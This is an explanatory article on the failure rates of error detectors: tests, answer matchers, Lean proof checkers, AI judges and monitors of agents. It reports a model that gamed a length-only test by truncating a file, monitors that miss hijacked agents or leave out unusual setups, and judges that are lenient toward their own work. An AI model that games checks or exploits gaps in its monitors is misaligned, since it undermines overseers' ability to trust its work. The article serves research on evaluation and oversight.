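# How Reliable Are Error Detectors? Failures of Automated Checks, AI Judges, Sources and Human Reviewers

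## What does it mean for an error detector to fail?

An error detector is any program, model or person used to tell wrong or harmful work from sound work. Examples include a spell checker, an accountant going through a ledger, and a language model that checks another AI system's actions for misbehaviour. Detectors matter to AI safety because many plans for using AI are made on the assumption that the systems will sometimes write bad code, state falsehoods or take harmful actions, and rely on detectors to catch these errors before they do damage. This approach is detection-based safety. The alternatives are to make errors rarer or to limit the harm they do.

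Developers usually mix the approaches. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one matters less. OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's coding agents is close to pure detection. According to IT Brief UK, an AI monitor reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and commands, and sends a person only the interactions that look problematic. The human reviewer can therefore correct the monitor's false alarms but not its misses, because the reviewer never sees the interactions it doesn't flag.

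### Four kinds of detector

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, sorts graders into code, models and humans. Checks against outside sources deserve a place of their own, which makes four:

- Fixed-rule checks follow written rules. Examples are a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one), a program that matches answers against a key, and a proof checker. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid work that takes an unexpected form.
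- AI judges are language models that grade or approve work. A judge that reads an AI agent's actions or reasoning in search of misbehaviour is a monitor. Judges can handle open-ended work, though the same judge may give different verdicts on different runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human experts.
- Checks that consult sources compare a claim with a document, a database or a search result. A model or a person usually does the comparing, but the verdict can be no better than the source.
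- Human reviewers are the usual standard for the other three. They are also slow and expensive, so they see only a fraction of the work.

Most of these detectors rely on a reference answer, which is the answer or label that people treat as correct when they score the work. If the reference answer is wrong, even a detector that works perfectly will give wrong verdicts.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

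A detector either flags an item or passes it, and the item is either wrong or sound. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and a detector misses 10% of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. The four possible results then come out like this:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 90 catches | 10 misses | 100 |
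| Output is sound | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct passes | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong items that the detector passes, here 10 out of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900. The base rate is the share of all items that are wrong before any checking, here 100 out of 10,000. The first two rates have different denominators, and much of the confusion about detectors comes from forgetting this. In this example the false-alarm rate is 5%, but about 85% of the alarms are false, because the 585 flagged items include 495 sound ones and only 90 real errors, or 5.5 false alarms for each real error.

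The detector's accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is about 95%. Passing everything unread would score 99%, because it would be right on all 9,900 sound outputs. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) likewise notes that a model predicting rare events can reach 99% accuracy and detect none of them. When errors are rare, accuracy mostly measures how often a detector passes sound work.

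The share of flags that are real goes by the name of precision, and it follows from the three rates. Writing b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The top line counts real errors that the detector flags, and the bottom line counts everything it flags. With the numbers above, that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%. If the detector stays exactly as it is and only the base rate changes, precision swings from excellent to nearly worthless:

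| Base rate | Catches per 10,000 outputs | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

At a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be real. As a rule of thumb, a detector of rare errors needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the base rate.

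Researchers mostly test detectors under conditions like those in the upper rows of the table. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or malfunctioning AI agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. In the test sets that mixed good and bad sessions, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. A company auditing its own agents would presumably find hijacks in a far smaller share of sessions. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacked, one of their own detectors would have a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

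Precision also depended on how many of the attack-free sessions were hard to tell from attacks. It ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% at the same attack rate. So a detector's false-alarm rate depends on the particular stream of work it checks, and so does its miss rate.

### Thresholds and ROC curves

Many detectors score how suspicious an item looks, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the detector flags an item. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

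Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give a worked case. They wanted to detect silent failures, in which an AI agent leaves a task unfinished and reports no error. The agents in question handled simulated airline and retail customers. Their detector combines three signals: how far the model's internal activity departs from its activity in successful runs, how far the text departs from the text of those runs, and whether any tool returned an error. To set the threshold they used successful runs alone. Allowing 5% false alarms, for instance, means flagging only runs that score higher than 95% of the successes. The results at three settings were these, with precision worked out for rarer failures by the formula above:

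| False alarms allowed | Failures missed | Precision in the test set (87% failures) | Precision at 5% failures | Precision at 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 99% | 38% | 10% |
| 10% | 37% | 98% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 29% | 96% | 16% | 3% |

These figures are rough because the test set had only 21 successful runs, so a single additional false alarm raises the rate from 5% to 10%. The tradeoff is still clear enough. Allowing four times as many false alarms reduces misses by less than a third, and even at the strictest setting, nine in ten flags are false when 1% of runs fail.

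A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. It plots the share of errors caught on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. When the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, it catches no errors and raises no false alarms, so its point is in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where the detector flags everything. Random guessing produces a diagonal line between these corners. A good detector's curve rises steeply at first because it catches most errors before it raises many false alarms. A pass-or-fail check with no adjustable threshold is a single point on the plot.

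Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but means it can mislead about whether one is usable. The hijack detector with 12.2 false alerts per true one had an AUROC of 0.879. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. With an openly available model, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on one benchmark, but under its own decision rule about nine in ten alerts would still be false at a 2% attack rate.

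The right threshold depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed errors. Naagarajan and Streif would set it by the number of alerts a team can handle. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, treats wrongly rejecting a sound account as a problem of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily correct the mistake, and wrongly accepting a misstated account as a problem of effectiveness. The same asymmetry holds for AI outputs as long as someone rechecks every flag, which is a considerable assumption when there are 495 false alarms for every 90 errors caught.

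### The same words for opposite mistakes

Most fields call a miss a false negative. A "positive" result in medicine means the test found the disease, and in monitoring it means the monitor found misconduct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, follows this usage and counts it as a false negative when a monitor classifies unethical conduct as ethical.

Research on answer verifiers, the programs and models that check an AI's answers and often determine its reward during training, does the opposite and uses "positive" to mean that the verifier accepted the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls it a "silent false positive" when a verifier accepts a wrong answer, the event it treats as dangerous.

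| Event | Monitoring, medicine, security | Answer verifiers | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss: wrong work passes | false negative | false positive | incorrect acceptance |
| False alarm: sound work gets flagged | false positive | false negative | incorrect rejection |

An answer checker with a 10% false-negative rate rejects a tenth of the correct answers. A reader who comes from medicine will conclude that it misses a tenth of the errors, but the rate doesn't measure missed errors.

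Sensitivity and specificity also swap meanings. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test identifies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, measure an AI judge's sensitivity on correct answers (such as 4 + 7 = 11) and its specificity on incorrect ones (such as 4 + 7 = 3), so the miss rate is one minus the specificity. A judge that approves everything therefore has perfect sensitivity and a miss rate of 100%. It would also give every model a score of 100%, however bad the model was. A formula can correct the scores from a better judge if both of its error rates are known.

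### Four ways to fail

A miss rate lumps together failures that have different causes and need different repairs.

Sometimes an error detector fails because it never examines the item, as when a customs officer opens one suitcase in fifty and the contraband is in another. Auditors use the term "sampling risk" for the danger of drawing a wrong conclusion from a sample, and this risk shrinks as the sample grows. Automated monitors can read far more than people can, but they still don't cover everything. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor does not cover a little under 0.1% of the traffic, mainly unusual or local setups. Those setups are not a random sample, so there is no particular reason to expect errors to be as rare there as elsewhere.

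The criterion can also be wrong. A spell checker passes "form" where the writer meant "from", because it tests only whether a word exists. In an accounting example from the PCAOB standard, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books will not reveal debts that the company never recorded. Wrong criteria also cause false alarms. Anthropic describes a test that marked "96.12" as wrong because the answer key held "96.124991…". This was one of several faults in the CORE-Bench benchmark, on which the model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. It scored 95% after researchers fixed the faults and gave it a less restrictive setup.

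In other cases the detector applies the right criterion to the wrong evidence, as when a traveller checks a departure time against last year's timetable. A booking agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A judge checking whether the customer has a flight can then get the wrong answer if it reads only the conversation.

Finally, a checker may look directly at an error and not notice it, as when a proofreader reads past "the the". The audit standard also notes that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document he is examining, in which case examining every document would not help.

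Addressing one of these causes does little about the others. A larger sample fixes only the first. A more capable judge may notice more in the material it is given, but as Gupta and Joshi point out about judges that score work against a written list of criteria, this does not fix a bad list. Comparing the judge's results with an answer key may not reveal the problem either, because the people who wrote the key may have used the same wrong criterion.

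## How often do tests, answer keys and proof checkers give the wrong verdict?

Fixed-rule checks give the same verdict on the same work every time, so they repeat their mistakes. Some hardly ever err, while some answer matchers reject more than half of the right answers. The error rate depends largely on what the check compares the work with, and on whether its writer considered other people's solutions.

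### Answer matchers

A program that grades mathematics answers usually works in three steps. It finds the final answer in the response, often by looking for a box that the model was told to put around it. It then standardises the answer's format, for instance by removing spaces and dollar signs. Finally, it compares the result with the answer key, as text, as a number or by algebra. The program can mark a right answer wrong if it misses the answer, mishandles its notation or fails to detect that it is equal to the key. It accepts a wrong answer only if that answer happens to match the key, which is rare.

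Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured the false alarms without any human grading. The method was to take 4,990 reference answers and rewrite them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewrite is then certainly a mistake. Four widely used configurations gave these results:

| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main source of the failures |
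|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, set to plain expressions | 53.8% | spaces and punctuation (74% of failures) |
| Math-Verify, set to LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | crashes, which leave no verdict at all |
| DeepSeek-Math text normaliser | 95.2% | spaces and punctuation (50%), fractions against decimals (32%) |

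The top two rows show the same software library with different settings, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Most of the failures are trivial. For example, the default setting accepts an expression but rejects the same expression with a full stop after it. Real models don't produce these rewrites in these proportions, so the percentages are not false-alarm rates in actual use. But they show that a model's benchmark score depends on a setting that researchers rarely report.

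The cascade also missed small errors in large numbers, because it lets a number differ from the key by one part in 10,000. It rejects 501 when the key is 500 but accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. When answers were off by one, it accepted all those it judged where the key was 10,000 or more, and none where the key was smaller. This pattern is not visible in the overall rate of 16%, and a model that trains against such a matcher may find the gap.

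*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 226,000 model-written responses that a common matcher had rejected. Two language models regraded them, and a response counted as correct only if both models agreed that it was. By that standard, 87,000 of the responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and by differences of notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

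The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, so the matcher's false-alarm rate, meaning the share of right answers it rejected, has to be lower here. The model wrote four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, or roughly a million responses. If nearly all the responses besides those rejections were right and passed, the matcher rejected about one right answer in ten. Gupta and Joshi report a similar figure from another study, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones.

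Matchers do much worse when answers are less uniform. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), three of them rejected 42% to 65% of the right answers to general-science questions. The answers they accepted were right 98% to 100% of the time.

A checker can avoid most of these errors by testing the property that matters instead of comparing the answer with a key. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used small AI-written programs, one for each mathematical claim, to test whether proposed counterexamples were valid. One of the researchers independently checked 177 of the programs' verdicts and confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. This method works only for claims where a program can test the answer directly, and each claim needs its own checker.

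### Wrong answer keys

When the key itself is wrong, a matcher rejects right answers and accepts any answer that repeats the key's mistake. Gupta and Joshi collect some rates:

- In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are faulty.
- In PRM800K, which labels the individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, about 20% of the labels are wrong.
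- In a sample of tasks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

They also describe a study that collected answers a model had supposedly got wrong, to use as deliberately wrong labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually right, because the key was incomplete or the matcher had failed to match equivalent answers.

A fixed number of wrong answer keys causes a larger share of rejections as models improve. Suppose 50 keys out of 1,000 are wrong. A model that answers 700 questions correctly will get about 335 rejections, about 35 of them unfair. A model that answers 990 correctly will get about 60 rejections, about 50 of them unfair. Someone who reads the better model's rejected answers to find its weaknesses will mostly find errors in the key.

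### Tests that reject sound programs

A unit-test suite checks what a program does on chosen inputs rather than how closely it resembles a stored solution. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI coding ability, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, each based on a problem that the project's developers have already fixed. The AI gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change, or patch, without seeing the tests. The grading program runs tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with regression tests, which check that everything else still works. It rejects the patch if any test fails.

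The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, without other fixes in mind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from the code checker Pylint, where the tests load a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. An AI that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests check what its code does. In another example, from the algebra library SymPy, the developers fixed three problems at once, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

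OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details; in 18.8%, they checked for things the description didn't specify; and 5.1% had other problems. All 138 had passed a 2024 review in which OpenAI had three experts check each task to remove unfair ones.

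About 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) were flawed, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests cause failures. The audit is also nearly useless for finding tests that are too lenient, because those make a task look solved and so keep it out of a sample of failures.

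OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

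This figure is a share of the whole benchmark, although nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It also combines two opposite faults. In 9.4% of the benchmark by the engineers' count, and 4.1% by the agents', the main problem was tests that check too little and so pass incomplete fixes. Excluding those tasks leaves roughly 23% to 25% of the benchmark. That agrees fairly well with an independent audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

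The best models still pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then at least a tenth of the benchmark must be broken tasks that these models pass. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and the models' memory of their training data may explain more. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it.

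### Tests that pass faulty programs

To find out how many faulty patches pass a benchmark's tests, researchers write more tests and run them on patches that have already passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11,041 patches by the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of them. The top agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it fell to fifth place.

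In one task, the web framework Django had to send a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so twenty-five patches passed it even though they would fail if someone supplied the password as a number.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to help write their tests in two stages. They started with tests that run the code affected by the fix. Then they had the model write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. Running more of the relevant code raised the number of tasks with newly exposed failures only from 190 to 198, whereas adding tests to catch the wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a changed line without checking what the line does, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*.

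The 19.78% is a share of the patches that passed, so it is not the original tests' miss rate. A rough miss rate can be calculated for the top agent, which passed 394 of 500 tasks under the old tests and 311 under the new ones. If the new verdicts are right, the old tests passed 83 faulty patches. They rejected 106 others. If all of those were faulty too, the old tests missed 83 of 189 faulty patches, or 44%. If some of the 106 were sound, as OpenAI's audit suggests, the miss rate was higher.

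Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that 53 of their 500 new suites required details of the developers' fix, and they corrected these suites before computing the results. With those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches. Alternative fixes are common enough for this problem to matter. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from what the developers had written.

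Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, tried to avoid the problem by writing tests for each patch. An AI agent reads the task description, identifies a possible fault and writes a test to expose it. The test counts only if the developers' solution passes it and a second agent agrees that the description calls for the behaviour being tested. On five coding benchmarks, this method refuted 1,545 of 4,487 patches that had passed, or 34.4%, and the share of tasks solved fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. Some of the faults were cheating. One task required a compressed file to be smaller than another, and the model cut the end off the file, which made it unreadable but still passed because the official test compared only the lengths.

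Tests in programming contests seem much more reliable. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs by human contestants that had passed the official tests on the contest site AtCoder.

| Audit | What had passed | Found faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 AI patches, SWE-bench Verified | 2,184 | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 AI patches, five benchmarks | 1,545 | 34.4% |
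| Xie and colleagues | 20,375 human programs, AtCoder | at least 906 | 4.4% |

Part of the reason is probably that contest organisers write their tests to reject strangers' wrong solutions, which open-source developers don't need to do. The rows also differ in who wrote the programs and how thoroughly the auditors checked, so averaging them would make no sense.

The AtCoder audit also shows that one wrong reference can affect many verdicts. The agent that did most of the work flagged 729 accepted programs. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 of these flags because the expected output, which came from eight reference programs, differed from the output of a larger pool of accepted programs. Of the 125, 123 were for a single problem.

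### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Someone first translates the problem into a formal statement. A person or an AI then writes a proof, and a small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules, whereas tests check only a sample of cases. If the kernel works properly, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. The kernel doesn't check whether that statement means what the mathematician had in mind.

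Translating a problem into formal language can introduce errors that are easy to overlook. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A translator may write "for every natural number" where the problem had "for every positive integer", which wrongly includes zero. The assumptions may also contradict each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the theorem is then true but worthless. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes contradictory assumptions in a theorem about the zeros of certain integrals. A translation of the formal statement back into ordinary language had been judged faithful, and only a review of the proof revealed the contradiction. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the original conclusion.

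In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks for such faults on 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, but this doesn't mean that nearly half the problems are faulty, because many findings are only warnings (for instance, about a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero), one problem can trigger several warnings, and the versions overlap heavily. In 398 cases the checks proved that there was a fault, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Automatic checks of this kind can't find a statement that is sound in itself but answers a different question.

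Faulty problem statements can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with proven faults, and two AI provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In other cases the formal version is easier than the original, and correcting it lowers the scores. The AI system Aristotle solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, number 124, in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the AI found a trivial proof. *ProofVMM* (2026) found similar mismatches in an audit of contributed proofs. In one, the result depended on five unproven assumptions that its statement left out.

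Language models can help find mistranslations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose as a challenge, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

The checking software can also be wrong, and in July 2026 this happened to Lean twice in a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports a fix for a kernel bug that made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

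The other bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The proof was false, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in how the kernel handled a certain kind of data type. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the trick worked even with comparator, the tool that users are supposed to run when they don't trust a proof's author. Nanoda, an independent checker, had a different bug and also accepted the false proof, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. According to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes, the Lean bug was fixed one hour after it was reported.

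Faults outside the kernel can have the same effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks next to a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text. People looking for bugs produced these examples, but false passes can also happen by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three supposed proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in an older version of Lean, which reported success although the kernel had never checked them in the ordinary way.

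No one knows how often proof checkers accept false proofs, but the known cases are few, and developers fixed the bugs quickly. The greater danger is probably that the theorem was mistranslated into the checker's formal language, at least when nobody is deliberately attacking the checker.

### Checks that never raise a false alarm

Proof checkers get their low error rate by requiring a complete proof. A checker can also do the opposite and flag work only when there is proof that it is wrong. Li and Hai (2026) do this for optimisation models in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. An optimisation model describes a decision, such as how much bread a bakery should bake, as a quantity to maximise and a list of limits, and a program called a solver finds the best plan. Language models can now write these models from a plain-language description, but the result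 often runs without errors and solves the wrong problem.

Li and Hai check an optimization model by changing a number in the problem, running the solver again and looking at how the best result moves. For example, giving a bakery more flour cannot reduce its maximum profit, because the bakery could leave the extra unused. If the profit falls, the model must be wrong, and the check can show this without a correct model for comparison. Li and Hai use several such rules and prove that a correct model satisfies all of them. In their experiments, the checks flagged none of 326 correct models. An earlier method, which flags a model if an extreme change to a number moves the result by less than 5%, flagged 54.9% of them, because a correct model's result may barely change when, for instance, the bakery already has more flour than it can use.

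But the checks missed 43.9% of the core errors that Li and Hai planted. Some misses are unavoidable. Li and Hai prove that the checks cannot detect a missing limit if that limit would never take effect in any of the test runs. For example, suppose the bakery's oven can hold 500 loaves a day but there is only enough flour for 200. A model that leaves out the oven's limit gives the same results as the correct one until a test supplies flour for more than 500 loaves. Tests that vary one number at a time also never catch a consistent mistake in the units of a single number, although swapping all the data for two interchangeable products can sometimes expose it.

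The guarantee against false alarms also has a condition. It applies only to numbers whose roles, such as capacity or cost, have been identified correctly, and in practice a language model has to infer these roles from the description. Among flagged optimization models that still reached the right optimal value, Li and Hai traced only 23.2% of the flags to real faults in the model. This group excludes models with wrong results, so it is bound to contain a disproportionate share of false alarms. A further consistency check removed most of the errors caused by misreading the description.

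## How often do AI judges and monitors miss errors?

Much of what AI systems produce, such as a customer-service conversation or a day of an AI agent's work on a company's servers, has no answer key or test suite. Developers therefore ask another language model to judge it. Researchers have measured miss rates from about 2% to more than 75% for these models, and much of the difference seems to depend on how obvious the errors are.

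### How researchers score a judge

An AI judge is an ordinary language model given a prompt that sets out the task, the work to grade and the criteria. The prompt asks for a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers, in a format that a program can read. For instance, in *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) showed models a task and an AI's response, and asked for an explanation and a probability from 0 to 100 that the response was a form of cheating. They used 50 as the threshold for flagging a response.

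Researchers usually compare an AI judge's verdicts with people's and report how often the two agree. When most of the work is sound, agreement can be high even if the judge misses most of the errors. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes an experiment at the National University of Singapore in which fourteen language models from 2025 or earlier wrote feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. All fourteen then graded the feedback. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

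Suppose a judge with these rates grades 1,000 pieces of feedback, of which people consider 100 invalid:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid feedback | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Invalid feedback | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 889 of the 1,000 items but misses 75 of the 100 bad ones. A reader who sees only "89% agreement with humans" would not suspect that it misses so many.

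Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It asks how much better two raters agree than they would if each gave the same proportion of each verdict but handed them out at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, people accept 90% of the items and the judge accepts 93.9%. By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.939 = 84.5% of the items and both would reject 0.1 × 0.061 = 0.6%, so they would agree on about 85.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.889 − 0.851) / (1 − 0.851), or about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is less misleading than the raw agreement of 89%, but it still combines misses and false alarms, so the two rates must be reported separately to show how many errors get through.

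Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. One of their benchmarks was MT-Bench, in which experts had compared 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers. Another was JudgeBench, 350 items in fields such as mathematics and coding with labels for objective correctness. These are the results for seven of the judges:

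| Judge (release) | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 83% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B (April 2025) | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 |
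| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 83% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 4.5 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. Chance agreement probably explains less than half of this gap. Raw agreement excludes the pairs that the experts called a tie. If each answer wins about half of the remaining pairs, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, well above the best judge's 0.51. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the ties. On RewardBench, where every pair has a better and a worse answer, the average gap was only 10 points.

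How well a judge performs also depends heavily on the benchmark. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 have nearly the same raw agreement on MT-Bench, but their kappas on JudgeBench are 0.31 and 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A team that picks a judge for its agreement with human preferences may therefore get one that is poor at spotting wrong answers. Applying miss rates from 2024 models to recent ones would also be a mistake, at least for questions with a definite answer.

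### Why judges miss errors

The judges in the AICET experiment were lenient and approved nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, the highest false-alarm rate of the fourteen judges. A measure from the psychology of perception, d′, can show whether such a judge is more discerning or only stricter. It converts the share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate into positions on a normal curve and takes the difference, so guessing scores 0 however strict the judge is. A judge that catches 25% of errors with 4% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.1, and so does Gemini 2.5 Pro. By this rough calculation, the model had a lower threshold for rejecting feedback than the others but was no better at telling good feedback from bad. Leniency can be reduced, for instance by rejecting work when only a few judges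 on a panel object, but this also produces more false alarms.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Position bias is how far the judge's actual share is from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 19.2 points, so it chose one position 69% of the time. Ignoring ties, its verdict must have changed in at least 38% of the pairs when the answers were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the verdict must have changed in at least 25%.

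Both of these models were also among the most consistent judges, with a reliability above 0.95 when Norman and colleagues repeated the same questions. But a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is not evidence of accuracy. Running each comparison in both orders reveals this position bias but requires twice as many judgments. Position bias matters most when ranking models against each other and doesn't arise when a monitor reads a single log. In 2023, researchers had also found a large bias toward longer answers, but it had nearly vanished in this study, where the correlation between length and verdict was at most about 0.01 for all 21 judges.

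There is less evidence here about whether judges favour their own work. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) cites a study by Khullar and colleagues in which monitors were more lenient towards work when its position in the conversation framed it as their own, but not when they were simply told they had produced it. If that holds generally, a model that reviews its own work in a fresh conversation may be stricter than one that continues the conversation in which it did the work.

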